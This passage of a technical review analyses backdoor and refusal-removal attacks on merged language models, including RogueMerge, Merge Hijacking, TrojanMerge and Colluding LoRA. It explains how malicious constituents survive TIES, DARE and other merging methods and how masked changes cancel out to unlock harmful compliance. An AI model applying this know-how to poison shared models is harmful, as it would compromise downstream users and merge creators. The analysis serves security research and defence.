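The 99 percent result is more impressive because the attacker had no triggered examples from the other constituent models' tasks. With 100 test prompts per task, the 100 percent result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

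Zhang and colleagues summarise their improvement as a rise from 20 percent to 100 percent. The 20 percent appears to be the 22.5 percent in-domain success that LoBAM, an older attack, averaged over four merging algorithms. LoBAM averaged 52 percent out of domain, so it did better than the 20 percent figure indicates, although it made the malicious model worse than the base model.

The merged model's gain in usefulness was mostly on the attacker's own task, following instructions, where accuracy was 36.3 percent, compared with 29.7 percent in the clean merge. Scores for mathematics and medicine rose by about a point each, and the multilingual score fell slightly.

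### What the two components contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested the components separately for jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) and for extracting system prompts. The table gives success rates in percent for merges by task arithmetic.

| Training method | Jailbreaking, in-domain | Jailbreaking, out-of-domain | System prompts, in-domain | System prompts, out-of-domain |
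|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean merge) | 3 | 18.3 | 9 | 6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4 | 41.7 | 10 | 13.5 |
| With simulated merges | 42 | 61 | 63 | 71.5 |
| With simulated merges and varied prompts | 76 | 67.7 | 78 | 78 |

Simulated merges account for most of the improvement. Adding robustness to varied prompts raises in-domain jailbreaking success by another 34 points but out-of-domain success by less than 7, as one would expect from a method that only considers nearby prompts. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the in-domain prompts in two ways, adding this robustness still raised success by 20 points for one rewording and 27 for the other.

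The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0 percent and the full method nearly 100 percent, but it isn't clear whether simulated merges alone would have been enough. A backdoor that prints one fixed output whenever a particular keyword appears may not need much help to work across varied prompts.

The backdoor needs a larger simulated disturbance than jailbreaking does. Zhang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.2 for the backdoor and system prompt extraction, four times the value for jailbreaking. They think these two attacks depend on a more precise pattern of activity in the network, which the other models in the merge can disrupt more easily. Attack success levelled off as $\delta$ increased, so an attacker could choose a value from the upper part of the range without seeing the victim's merge.

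### Other coefficients, partners and base models

The attacks on Llama-3-8B still worked when the malicious model's coefficient varied between 0.25 and 0.4, with somewhat lower success at the bottom of that range. Zhang and colleagues argue that merge creators rarely use much smaller coefficients, such as 0.1, because the model would then contribute too little of its skill. That argument is reasonable for task arithmetic, but averaging five or more models gives each a coefficient of 0.2 or less, which is below the tested range.

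They also kept the malicious coefficient fixed and varied the benign ones. The backdoor worked on about 99 percent of prompts when the benign coefficients were between 0.2 and 0.4, but on only 85.5 percent when they were between 0.4 and 0.5. The benign models can evidently interfere with the backdoor even if their task vectors are almost perpendicular to it.

Jailbreaking success fell from 88 percent to 63.8 percent as the number of merged tasks rose to five. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to dilution, but if they kept the coefficient constant, as task arithmetic normally does, interference is the more likely cause. These merges were a demanding test because they also included a model trained specifically to refuse harmful requests. Both attacks performed about the same when the researchers replaced one benign task with another, or advertised the malicious model for medical or multilingual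 questions instead of instruction following.

Results for the backdoor varied more between base models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it worked on 73 percent of in-domain prompts and 88.7 percent of out-of-domain ones, well below the results for Llama. It worked on 79.2 percent of all prompts on Qwen3 and 100 percent on Granite 3.3 8B, a model from IBM. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as model-agnostic and correctly emphasise that jailbreaking worked better on Qwen-2.5-7B than on Llama, but the backdoor worked less well. The lower in-domain figure is odd because the attacker trained on that kind of prompt. Perhaps Qwen's better instruction-following competes with the backdoor when a prompt asks for a specific answer format.

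The test with mismatched base models, in which backdoor success fell from 99.3 percent to 84.3 percent, also fits the idea of a disturbance. If the merge creator uses a further-trained base model with weights $\theta'_{\text{base}}$, the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\tau_{\text{adv}} + \Big[(\theta'_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + \sum_{j \neq \text{adv}}\lambda_j\tau_j\Big].$$

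The difference between the two base models is added to the other unknown changes in the brackets, but no coefficient scales it down. Jailbreaking worked about as well with mismatched models (71.5 percent) as with matching ones (69.8 percent). This agrees with the earlier finding that the backdoor is more sensitive to interference than jailbreaking.

### Three other threats

RogueMerge can also make a merged model more vulnerable to attacks that need no planted trigger. Under task arithmetic, jailbreaking and the extraction of system prompts succeeded far more often than in clean merges, as the table of components shows. Success rates rose less for prompt injection, in which text inside the input replaces the user's instructions. It succeeded 53 percent of the time in-domain and 47 percent out-of-domain, compared with 33 and 34 percent in clean merges. Zhang and colleagues explain that prompt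 injection counts as successful only if the model also performs the injected task correctly, which a weak model often can't do. When the attacker alternated between training a single malicious constituent for the backdoor and for jailbreaking, both attacks worked almost as well as they did separately.

### Conflicting measurements of Merge Hijacking

Yuan and colleagues report that Merge Hijacking works on 100 percent of triggered prompts in merged Llama-3-8B models. Zhang and colleagues tested their own adaptation of the attack on the same base model, also merging with task arithmetic, and found that it worked on 0 percent. Their malicious model responded to the trigger before the merge, so merging removed the backdoor.

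The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Merged tasks | Three classification tasks with short answers | Four tasks, most with longer answers |
| Training examples per constituent | 500 | 20,000 |
| Data for the backdoor vector | Four datasets, with the trigger in 20 percent of examples | One dataset, with the trigger in half the examples |
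| Malicious model's coefficient | About 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Attacker's output | One fixed word | A web address |
| Reported success after merging | 100 percent | 0 percent |

The coefficient can't explain the gap. The values are nearly equal, and Yuan and colleagues found that the attack still worked well when the malicious model's share was only 0.2.

The criterion for success is also similar, since both groups look for a fixed string. A web address takes more tokens than a single word, and Yuan and colleagues found that longer outputs were harder to produce. But a five-token address would appear in fewer than 1 percent of answers only if the average probability of each token fell below about 40 percent. The merge must already have weakened the backdoor considerably for length to make that much difference.

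Using one dataset instead of four for the backdoor vector probably weakened the attack, but not enough to explain the result by itself. In the original experiments, a single dataset still gave a success rate of 87 percent.

The amount of training is a more likely cause. Yuan and colleagues trained on 500 examples four times, for a total of 2,000, while Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples once. Ten times as much training should produce longer benign task vectors, which interfere more with the backdoor. This would also fit the lower success rates Yuan and colleagues got with published mathematics models.

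Longer training could also weaken the malicious model itself. During Merge Hijacking's final fine-tuning, the trigger already works at full strength, so the loss does not penalize losing the extra strength that the backdoor will need once merging dilutes it. Most of the enlargement may survive fine-tuning on 500 examples but not on 20,000.

The enlargement factor may also have been too small. Zhang and colleagues kept Merge Hijacking's original settings, including a factor of 2, but searched for a suitable factor for LoBAM, which partly survived their merges. LoBAM had needed a factor above 2 in Yuan and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues say that further tuning of the older attacks brought only marginal gains, but they give no figures.

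Another possibility is that the adaptation left out the random thinning of the backdoor vector. *RogueMerge* describes subtracting one model from the other, adding the difference to the base model and fine-tuning the result, but it doesn't mention thinning. Omitting that step reduced success to about a third in the original experiments.

Both measurements could therefore be correct for the merges each group built. Training Merge Hijacking's constituent models on 500 examples and then on 20,000, with everything else unchanged, would test the most likely explanation. The claim in *RogueMerge* that earlier work covered only classifiers is too strong, since Yuan and colleagues also tested their attack on mathematics and coding problems that need long answers.

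### The search for a replication

Chen and colleagues come closest to an independent check. They adapted Merge Hijacking to make models comply with harmful requests, and tested both the version described earlier and one with extra fine-tuning to hide the backdoor before the merge. The table shows the percentage of times the trigger worked in the second version under task arithmetic.

| Base model | Malicious model alone | Merged with one other model | Merged with two other models |
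|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 46.7 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35 | 46.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

On Llama and Gemma, the backdoor survived a merge with one partner, but with two it succeeded no more often than in clean merges. The version without the extra fine-tuning showed the same drop from a much higher starting point. These results make the failure that Zhang and colleagues measured more believable, but they don't contradict the original figure, because Chen and colleagues chose a harder target than one fixed word. The Qwen result is weak evidence about merging, since the backdoor barely worked to begin with.

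Chen et al. and Zhang et al. both used Merge Hijacking as a baseline for their own attacks, so neither group had much reason to make it work as well as possible. Neither repeated the original experiment, which used three classification tasks and one-word output, and nobody else appears to have published a replication. RogueMerge's results also come only from its developers. Their paper has passed peer review for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and they have released code that would let others check the results.

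## How trimming, sign election and random dropping act on a backdoor

Averaging and task arithmetic shrink every entry of the malicious task vector by the same proportion. TIES and DARE delete some entries and preserve or enlarge others, so the merged model does not contain a scaled-down copy of the attacker's task vector. This can help or harm the backdoor, depending on which weights encode it.

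### How TIES works

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) is meant to fix two problems with plain averaging. A weight may matter a lot to one constituent and very little to the others, and averaging then makes that constituent's large change much smaller because the others barely changed the weight. Constituents can also change the same weight in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel.

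Merging usually weakens a backdoor by shrinking large changes that only one constituent model makes. TIES protects these changes, and it cannot distinguish useful ones from malicious ones.

The method has three steps. In the trimming step, the merge creator ranks the entries of each task vector $\tau_i$ by absolute size, keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero, which gives the trimmed vector $\hat\tau_i$. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the top 20 percent of entries worked about as well as keeping all of them, on average over eleven fine-tuned models.

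Next, the constituents "elect" a sign for each weight $j$:

$$\gamma_j = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat\tau_{i,j}\Big).$$

The size of each change counts in this vote, so one large change can outvote several small ones.

Finally, the merge creator averages only the entries that agree with the elected sign. If $A_j$ is the set of constituents that agree at weight $j$, then

$$\tau_{\text{merged},j} = \frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{i \in A_j} \hat\tau_{i,j}, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{merged}}.$$

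This average leaves out trimmed entries, whereas an ordinary average would count them as zeros and shrink the result. A change that only one constituent keeps therefore stays at full size until it is multiplied by $\lambda$.

Merge creators have good reasons to use TIES. When Yadav and colleagues tuned each method on held-out data, merged ViT-B/32 models scored 73.6 percent with TIES and 70.1 percent with task arithmetic. When no such data is available, they recommend keeping the top 20 percent and setting $\lambda = 1$. With these settings, TIES scored 72.4 percent on the same encoder, compared with 60.4 percent for task arithmetic at its recommended coefficient of 0.4. Without tuning, however, task arithmetic did better on one of the two language models they tested.

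### A TIES example

In this invented example, $\lambda = 1$ and a merge creator combines one malicious and two benign constituent models, each with only five weights, keeping the two largest entries of each task vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious constituent | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.6 |
| Benign constituent A | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
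| Benign constituent B | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Plain average | 0.133 | −0.067 | 0.267 | 0.25 | −0.167 |
| TIES | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

Trimming leaves the malicious constituent with 0.9 and −0.6, at weights 1 and 5. Neither benign constituent keeps its change to those weights, so both malicious entries survive at full size. Plain averaging would have reduced them to 0.133 and −0.167. The remaining signs conflict only at weight 2, where B's −0.6 is larger in magnitude than A's 0.5, so sign election discards A's change.

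Trimming also deletes the attacker's 0.4 at weight 3, because it is only the third-largest entry in the malicious vector. The 0.3 at that weight in the merged model comes entirely from A. A backdoor that needed weight 3 would have to rely on a benign model that happened to move that weight in the right direction.

If each of $N$ constituents kept a random fifth of its entries, the other $N-1$ would all have trimmed a given weight, leaving a malicious entry there unopposed, with probability $0.8^{N-1}$. That is 64 percent for three constituents and 33 percent for six. The true figures are probably lower, because fine-tuning tends to change some layers more than others and the large entries will overlap. Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts after trimming even with two models, and the conflicts became more common as they added models.

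Enlarging a malicious task vector helps it win the sign election but doesn't protect it from trimming, because TIES ranks each entry only against others in the same vector, and doubling them all leaves the ranking unchanged. To get more of the backdoor through trimming, the attacker has to enlarge the backdoor changes relative to the useful ones, as LoBAM does.

### Two ways to scale a TIES merge

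Papers disagree about the last step of TIES. Yadav and colleagues multiply $\lambda$ by the average of the agreeing entries, and *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* gives the same formula. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues write $\phi(\tau_i)$ for what remains of a task vector after trimming and sign election, and multiply $\lambda$ by the sum:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\tau_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.3.$$

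Whether a merge averages or sums the retained changes makes a big difference to an attacker. Suppose four constituents agree on a change of 0.5 to one weight, and only the malicious constituent keeps a change of 0.9 to another. Averaging over the constituents that keep each change, with $\lambda = 1$, gives 0.5 for the shared change and 0.9 for the malicious one. Summing with $\lambda = 0.3$ gives 0.6 and 0.27. Compared with summing, averaging therefore favours changes that only one constituent makes, as most backdoor changes are likely to be.

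When TIES sums the surviving entries, a malicious entry is no stronger than under task arithmetic with the same coefficient, unless an opposing benign change would have partly cancelled it under task arithmetic. The attacker loses the trimmed entries and gains little. A result for "TIES" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula and coefficient the researchers used.

### How DARE works

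Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, proposed DARE, short for "drop and rescale", which deletes entries at random regardless of their size. With a drop rate of $p$, each entry becomes

$$\hat\tau_j = \begin{cases} \tau_j/(1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p, \\ 0 & \text{with probability } p. \end{cases}$$

With $p = 0.9$, DARE deletes about nine in ten entries of each task vector and multiplies each remaining entry by 10. The merge creator then combines the resulting vectors with any other method, such as task arithmetic. Merge Hijacking deletes entries from its backdoor vector in a similar way before the attacker uploads the model, but it favours keeping large entries.

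The rescaling keeps the expected value of every entry the same, since $(1-p)\cdot\tau_j/(1-p) = \tau_j$. Yu and colleagues use this to show that the expected output of a linear layer doesn't change either. In their experiments, DARE could often delete 90 percent of a task vector, and sometimes 99 percent, with little loss of performance. The drop rate could be higher for larger models. Without rescaling, deleting just 30 or 40 percent of the entries made the models noticeably worse.

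DARE depends on the weight changes being small. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changed each weight by less than 0.002, but continued pretraining could produce changes of around 0.03, and DARE stopped working when changes reached that size. They also used DARE to build a merged model that ranked first among 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Their proof covers the average over all random draws. A merge creator normally makes one draw, and the deletions are permanent, so an attacker also needs to know how much a single draw is likely to differ from the average.

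### A DARE example

Suppose a backdoor raises the target's score by 10 points in total, and entry $j$ of the task vector contributes $a_j$ of them. If the contributions simply add up, DARE leaves the expected total at 10 but gives it a variance of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j a_j^2.$$

When $n$ entries contribute equally, each $a_j$ is $10/n$, and the standard deviation is

$$10\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,n}}.$$

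The table gives the standard deviation for two drop rates. The lower rate matches the community recipe described earlier, which keeps 80 percent of the entries.

| Entries that carry the backdoor | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

With 10,000 entries, the enlargement of the surviving entries almost makes up for the deletions, and the effect stays close to 10 even at the higher drop rate. With ten entries and $p = 0.9$, the result depends mostly on chance. DARE has a 35 percent chance of deleting all ten, which removes the backdoor, a 39 percent chance of leaving exactly one, which keeps the effect at 10, and a 26 percent chance of leaving two or more, which at least doubles the effect.

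The same weights are missing for every input to the merged model. A bad draw would therefore disable the backdoor for all triggered inputs, rather than for about a third of them. In an experiment with a single merge, the measured success rate of the same attack could be near 100 percent or near zero, depending on the draw.

### DELLA, Breadcrumbs and AIM

DELLA drops entries at random but is more likely to keep large ones. A large malicious entry is therefore likely to survive DELLA but not certain to, whereas TIES trimming always keeps an entry that ranks high enough. The *LFM2 Technical Report* describes using DELLA with the sign election and averaging steps from TIES.

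Model Breadcrumbs deletes both the largest and the smallest entries in each layer, according to *MergePrint* (2024), a paper on ownership marks that survive merging. It is the only one of these methods that deliberately removes the biggest changes, so it should weaken a backdoor that depends on a few exceptionally large entries.

*Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (Heyrani Nobari, ArjomandBigdeli et al., 2025) describes AIM, which can be added to any other merging method. The merge creator runs sample texts through the language models and uses the resulting internal activity to decide which weights to prioritize. The sample texts don't have to come from the merged tasks, and they presumably contain no trigger, so the activity doesn't directly indicate which weights the backdoor uses.

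### Concentrated and spread-out backdoors

The two worked examples suggest that a backdoor survives trimming better when it is concentrated in a few large weight changes, and survives random dropping better when it is spread over many. This inference comes from simple arithmetic, not experiments, and it assumes that each weight contributes separately to the backdoor, which isn't true in a real network.

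In a large model, a backdoor can be concentrated enough to survive trimming and still be spread across enough weights to survive random dropping. Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion weights, so trimming a full task vector to its top 20 percent would leave about 1.6 billion entries. A backdoor carried by 10,000 of the largest entries would easily survive that trimming, and DARE with a drop rate of $p = 0.9$ would change its strength by only about 3 percent.

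LoRA makes it easy to spread a backdoor across many weights because, although it trains few values, the resulting matrix $BA$ normally has non-zero entries almost everywhere. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues converted their LoRA updates into full weight changes before merging, so DARE deleted entries from these dense matrices rather than from the small matrices $A$ and $B$.

Combining random dropping with sign election could strengthen a backdoor. DARE-TIES combines them by replacing trimming with random dropping and keeping the sign election and averaging steps. With three constituents and $p = 0.9$, a malicious entry that survives is rescaled to ten times its original size and has an 81 percent chance of being the only survivor at its weight. If it is the only survivor, averaging does not reduce it. With $\lambda = 1$, the merged model therefore keeps at least 81 percent of each malicious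 entry on average, compared with 33 percent in a plain average of three models. The same arithmetic applies to benign constituents, which is why the method is useful.

### Results by merging algorithm

The table shows attack success rates in percent. The attacks differ in model, task and definition of success, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The first four rows are for CIFAR100 images. A dash means the result isn't part of the comparison.

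| Attack | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE | DELLA | Breadcrumbs | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.99 | 1.98 | – | – | – | – |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 20.88 | 12.89 | – | – | – | – |
| BadMerging's patch with an honest CIFAR100 model | 18.2 | 52.27 | – | – | – | – |
| BadMerging | 98.14 | 99.26 | – | – | – | – |
| Merge Hijacking, MRPC | 100 | – | 94.6 | 95.4 | 92.6 | – |
| LoBAM backdoor, out-of-domain prompts | 38.7 | 69.7 | – | 73.7 | – | 25.3 |
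| RogueMerge backdoor, out-of-domain prompts | 99 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 100 | 98.3 | 99 |
| RogueMerge jailbreaking, in-domain prompts | 76 | 92 | 89 | 54 | 80 | 87 |
| RogueMerge jailbreaking, out-of-domain prompts | 67.7 | 72.3 | 66.3 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 71.7 |

### TIES and image backdoors

Ordinary image backdoors do worse under TIES than under task arithmetic. *BadMerging* reports this for BadNets, TrojanNN and Dynamic Backdoor, with either CIFAR100 or ImageNet100 as the attacker's task. We would expect this from the summing version of TIES with $\lambda = 0.3$, which deletes part of the backdoor and doesn't strengthen the rest.

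With an honest CIFAR100 model, BadMerging's optimised patch showed the opposite pattern, with its success rate rising from 18 percent under task arithmetic to 52 percent under TIES. With an honest ImageNet100 model, it rose from 34 to 47 percent. Zhang and colleagues explain this as they do for RegMean, by saying that the merged models stay closer to the base model. They don't give measurements of that distance alongside the results, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

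If the entries of a task vector follow a bell curve, the largest fifth by magnitude contain about 65 percent of its squared length. Trimming to that fifth would therefore leave about 65 percent of the vector's strength in its original direction, so a coefficient of 0.3 would act roughly like 0.2. In the earlier toy example, the patch began to overcome the honest model's resistance at 0.2.

When the target is on-task, the full BadMerging attack works about equally well under either algorithm. Off-task attacks were slightly weaker under TIES for four of the five target classes, and the largest drop was for the car class, from 96 to 90 percent. However, *From Parameters to Feature Space* repeated the attack on the same car class and found slightly higher success under TIES, 99.7 percent compared with 98.4 percent. The patch also changed more predictions under TIES on the five tasks it wasn't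 aimed at, 79 percent compared with 70 percent. The weak car model in that experiment may explain the difference.

### Enlarged backdoors in language models

The LoBAM results in *RogueMerge* fit the idea that selecting entries by size favours large malicious changes. On out-of-domain prompts, the backdoor worked nearly twice as often under TIES and DELLA as under task arithmetic. On in-domain prompts, its success rate was 13 percent under task arithmetic, 26 percent under TIES and 45 percent under DELLA.

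The gap between task arithmetic and TIES is even wider for the version of Merge Hijacking that Chen and colleagues adapted for harmful requests. In three-model merges based on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack usually failed under task arithmetic and usually worked under TIES. Task arithmetic scales down every malicious entry, whereas TIES can leave the largest ones undivided. Other differences in merge settings might contribute, but this result is the clearest sign that TIES can preserve a backdoor that would otherwise fade.

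Yuan and colleagues tested the original Merge Hijacking attack with DARE, DELLA and Breadcrumbs. On Llama-3-8B, its success rate fell from 100 percent under task arithmetic to between 92 and 97 percent across the three merged tasks. With 500 test prompts per task, differences of a couple of points between the three methods could be chance, but the drop from 100 percent is too large to be. Ordinary BadNets backdoors failed under all four algorithms, so random dropping and removing extreme entries don't help a backdoor that already fails under task arithmetic.

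DARE also had almost no effect on the clean merge, whose accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the task arithmetic result on every task. Both the useful skills and the backdoor seem to have been spread over enough weights for the random changes to balance out. This is unsurprising because the models used LoRA, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about how DARE would affect a concentrated backdoor.

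The most informative result for Breadcrumbs comes from Yuan and colleagues' version of LoBAM with an enlargement factor of 3.5. The trigger worked every time under both task arithmetic and Breadcrumbs, but accuracy on hate speech detection rose from 61 percent under task arithmetic to 80 percent under Breadcrumbs, and accuracy on QNLI rose from 72 to 84 percent. Removing extreme entries apparently undid much of the damage to other contributors' tasks without weakening the backdoor, which suggests that the backdoor didn't depend on the very largest changes. A merge creator who used Breadcrumbs would have had less reason to suspect an attack. However, accuracy on the attacker's own task stayed at 50 percent, so the malicious model would still have looked useless.

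### RogueMerge under six algorithms

RogueMerge's backdoor worked on at least 96 percent of prompts under all six algorithms. Zhang and colleagues argue that these algorithms preserve the parts of a task vector that matter most to the model's behaviour, and that the attack's training stores the backdoor in those parts instead of relying on unusually large entries. The high success rates are consistent with this, but also with a backdoor that is simply strong and spread across many entries. Deleting the largest entries of the malicious task vector in steps, and checking when the backdoor fails, would help distinguish the two explanations.

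Zhang and colleagues think the backdoor and system prompt extraction depend on precise patterns. If the patterns involve fewer weights than jailbreaking does, random dropping should affect those two attacks more. There is weak evidence that it does. Of the six algorithms, DARE had the lowest success rate for the backdoor on out-of-domain prompts. It also had the lowest rate for system prompt extraction on in-domain prompts, at 64 percent, compared with 75 to 80 percent for the others. Jailbreaking on in-domain prompts succeeded more often under DARE than under task arithmetic. But each in-domain test used only 100 prompts, and an unlucky random draw could produce a gap of this size.

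Under DELLA, jailbreaking succeeded on 54 percent of in-domain prompts, the lowest rate of any algorithm. Zhang and colleagues say that DELLA's size-based sampling, which works row by row through each weight matrix, discards critical parts of the attack. They didn't test this directly, and other results in the same experiments don't fit it well. RogueMerge's own backdoor worked every time under DELLA, and LoBAM's backdoor worked better there than under task arithmetic, TIES or AIM.

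The attack also looks weaker under DELLA than under TIES partly because their clean merges behave differently. On out-of-domain prompts, a clean merge complied with 20 percent of jailbreaking attempts under DELLA and 36 percent under TIES. The attack therefore raised compliance by 41 points under DELLA and 36 points under TIES, even though its raw success rate was lower under DELLA. On in-domain prompts, clean merges almost never complied, so differences between them don't explain the drop there.

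The safety-trained model in the jailbreaking merges may better explain the drop. DELLA gave a lower out-of-domain jailbreaking rate than task arithmetic, TIES or AIM for all four attack methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, including ordinary fine-tuning. Perhaps DELLA preserves more of the safety model's changes, or gives them more influence when they conflict with the attacker's. Repeating the comparison without the safety model would test this explanation.

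### TIES and attempts to remove a backdoor

*Lethe* (2025) tested four methods of merging a backdoored Llama 2 with a clean model to dilute the backdoor. The methods reduced attack success to below 10 percent in most cases, but TIES noticeably lowered accuracy on clean inputs. The paper chose SLERP, which moves between two sets of weights along a curve instead of a straight line, because it was effective, stable and fast. TIES therefore doesn't preserve every backdoor, particularly when the other model in the merge is meant to counteract it.

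Backdoors that survive TIES may be harder to remove. Chen and colleagues applied two clean-up methods, pruning and CROW, to merged models containing their SMOKE backdoor. Both worked on models merged with task arithmetic or DARE, but on models merged with TIES the trigger still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. They suggest that the way TIES handles signs may be responsible. Another possibility is that TIES leaves the surviving malicious entries at close to full strength, so a clean-up method has to remove more of them before the backdoor stops working.

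## Harmful behaviour that appears only after merging

The backdoors described so far already work in the malicious constituent model, so a merge creator who knew the trigger could find them there. A merge-conditional backdoor is active only in the merged model. Merging dilutes an attacker's weight changes, but it also cancels changes that point in opposite directions. If one of the cancelled changes was suppressing harmful behaviour, that behaviour appears in the merged model.

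### Toy example: two harmless models

In a toy example, each model has only two weights. A model behaves harmfully when its first weight is at least 1 and its second is within 0.2 of 0. The base model has weights (0, 0), and an attacker publishes models A and B.

| Model | Weights | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | No |
| B | (1, −1) | No |
| Average of A and B | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Task arithmetic with λ = 0.3 | (0.6, 0) | No |
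| 60 percent A, 40 percent B | (1, 0.2) | Yes |
| 90 percent A, 10 percent B | (1, 0.8) | No |

Both models contain the entire harmful change in their first weight, and their second weight masks it. Averaging the models preserves the harmful change at full strength because both share it, but the masks differ between the models and cancel out.

The example works because the harmless models lie on both sides of a harmful strip. If the set of harmless weights were convex, meaning that it contained the straight line between any two harmless models, no average of harmless models could be harmful. But a neural network's set of harmless weights is not guaranteed to be convex.

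Merging safe models usually gives a safe model. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged all ten pairs of five fine-tuned language models and tested the merged models on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. These complied with almost none of the requests. An attacker therefore has to arrange the cancellation, which is easiest for someone who supplies more than one of the models being merged.

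### MergeBackdoor

In MergeBackdoor, Wang and colleagues jointly train the models that will be merged. They aim for the trigger to have no effect on any model alone but to activate the backdoor in the merged model.

The experiments covered image classifiers (ViT), text classifiers (BERT) and two language models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, on twelve datasets. Each merge combined models for two tasks, such as recognising everyday objects and recognising handwritten digits, or classifying film reviews and classifying news topics. The merging methods were averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

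Wang and colleagues report that attack success was at the level of random guessing before merging and close to 100 percent after. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignored the trigger would still put about 10 percent of test images in the target class, and with two it would put half of them there. Both the constituent and merged models had accuracy on clean inputs comparable to that of normally trained models under the same merge settings.

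Changing the merge settings gave little protection. Wang and colleagues varied the coefficients, the relative weight of the two models, and the share of entries that TIES and DARE delete. They found that attack success could stay high wherever the merged model kept its normal performance. The toy example suggests why, since lowering λ to 0.3 avoids the harmful behaviour but shrinks each model's useful changes by just as much.

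### TrojanMerge

TrojanMerge attacks safety training instead of planting a trigger. Li and colleagues first work out a weight change $D$ that would make a model stop refusing harmful requests. They then give each of two constituents a different change, chosen so that the two average to $D$. Any such pair has the form

$$D_1 = D + R, \qquad D_2 = D - R,$$

where $R$ is half the difference between them. This is the toy example again, with $D$ as the first weight and $R$ as the mask. If the merge creator gives the constituents shares of $x$ and $1-x$ and multiplies the result by a scaling factor $s$, the merged model contains

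$$s\,\big[D + (2x-1)\,R\big].$$

Merging the models in equal shares removes the mask completely. A fifth of the mask remains at $x = 0.6$, and four fifths remains at $x = 0.9$. The merged Mistral models complied with 84.8 percent of harmful requests at $x = 0.6$ and 46.9 percent at $x = 0.9$, which fits the formula well.

The attack's success also depends on the scaling factor $s$. The attack had little effect when $s$ was 0.4 or lower, and compliance rose sharply around 0.6. With equal shares, $s = 0.6$ gives each constituent a coefficient of 0.3. This is the common setting for task arithmetic, so a merge creator who used it would be near the point where the attack starts to work.

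The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that produced a harmful answer. Merges are by task arithmetic.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First constituent, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| First constituent, modified | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Second constituent, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Second constituent, modified | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
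| Merge of the modified models | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

Li and colleagues say that the modified constituents are about as safe as the originals, which is true of both Mistral models and one Llama 3 model. The other three went from answering between 1 and 8 percent of harmful requests to between 23 and 29 percent, an increase that anyone who ran the same test before merging would notice. The modified Mistral models are hard to tell from the originals partly because the originals were already fairly unsafe.

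The attack also worked with other merging algorithms. Across the three model families, the share of harmful answers averaged 77 percent with DARE, 79 percent with TIES and 74 percent with KnOTS, which uses a matrix decomposition to align the constituent models' weight changes before merging them. The average for task arithmetic was similar, at 79 percent, although wherever Li and colleagues didn't specify settings, they chose the ones that produced the highest share of harmful answers.

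A high drop rate in DARE disrupted the attack on the Llama models. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to only 14 percent of requests when DARE deleted 80 percent of each task vector. This probably happened because DARE deletes entries from the two vectors independently. An entry of the mask cancels only if both copies survive or both disappear. The chance that exactly one survives is 32 percent at drop rates of both 0.2 and 0.8, but DARE multiplies the survivor by 1.25 at 0.2 and by 5 at 0.8, which leaves much more of the mask at the higher rate. However, Mistral's rate of harmful answers stayed above 63 percent at every drop rate, so this explanation is incomplete.

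The merged models were also less capable, scoring between 7 and 10 percentage points lower on MMLU than merges of the original models.

### Two adapters that remove refusals together

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) avoids most of these weaknesses. The attacker publishes two LoRA adapters, one for Shakespearean style and one for mathematics. Each on its own does its advertised job and leaves the model's refusals intact, but a model that loads both complies with harmful requests without a trigger, as with TrojanMerge.

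Ding tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 2B. With one adapter loaded, none of them gave a harmful answer to any AdvBench test request, according to two automated classifiers. With both loaded, they gave harmful answers to 98 to 100 percent of requests according to one classifier and 80 to 91 percent according to the other. On HarmBench, a harder collection that Ding had not used for training, the second classifier rated 48 to 69 percent of answers harmful. MMLU scores with both adapters stayed within one point of the original model's.

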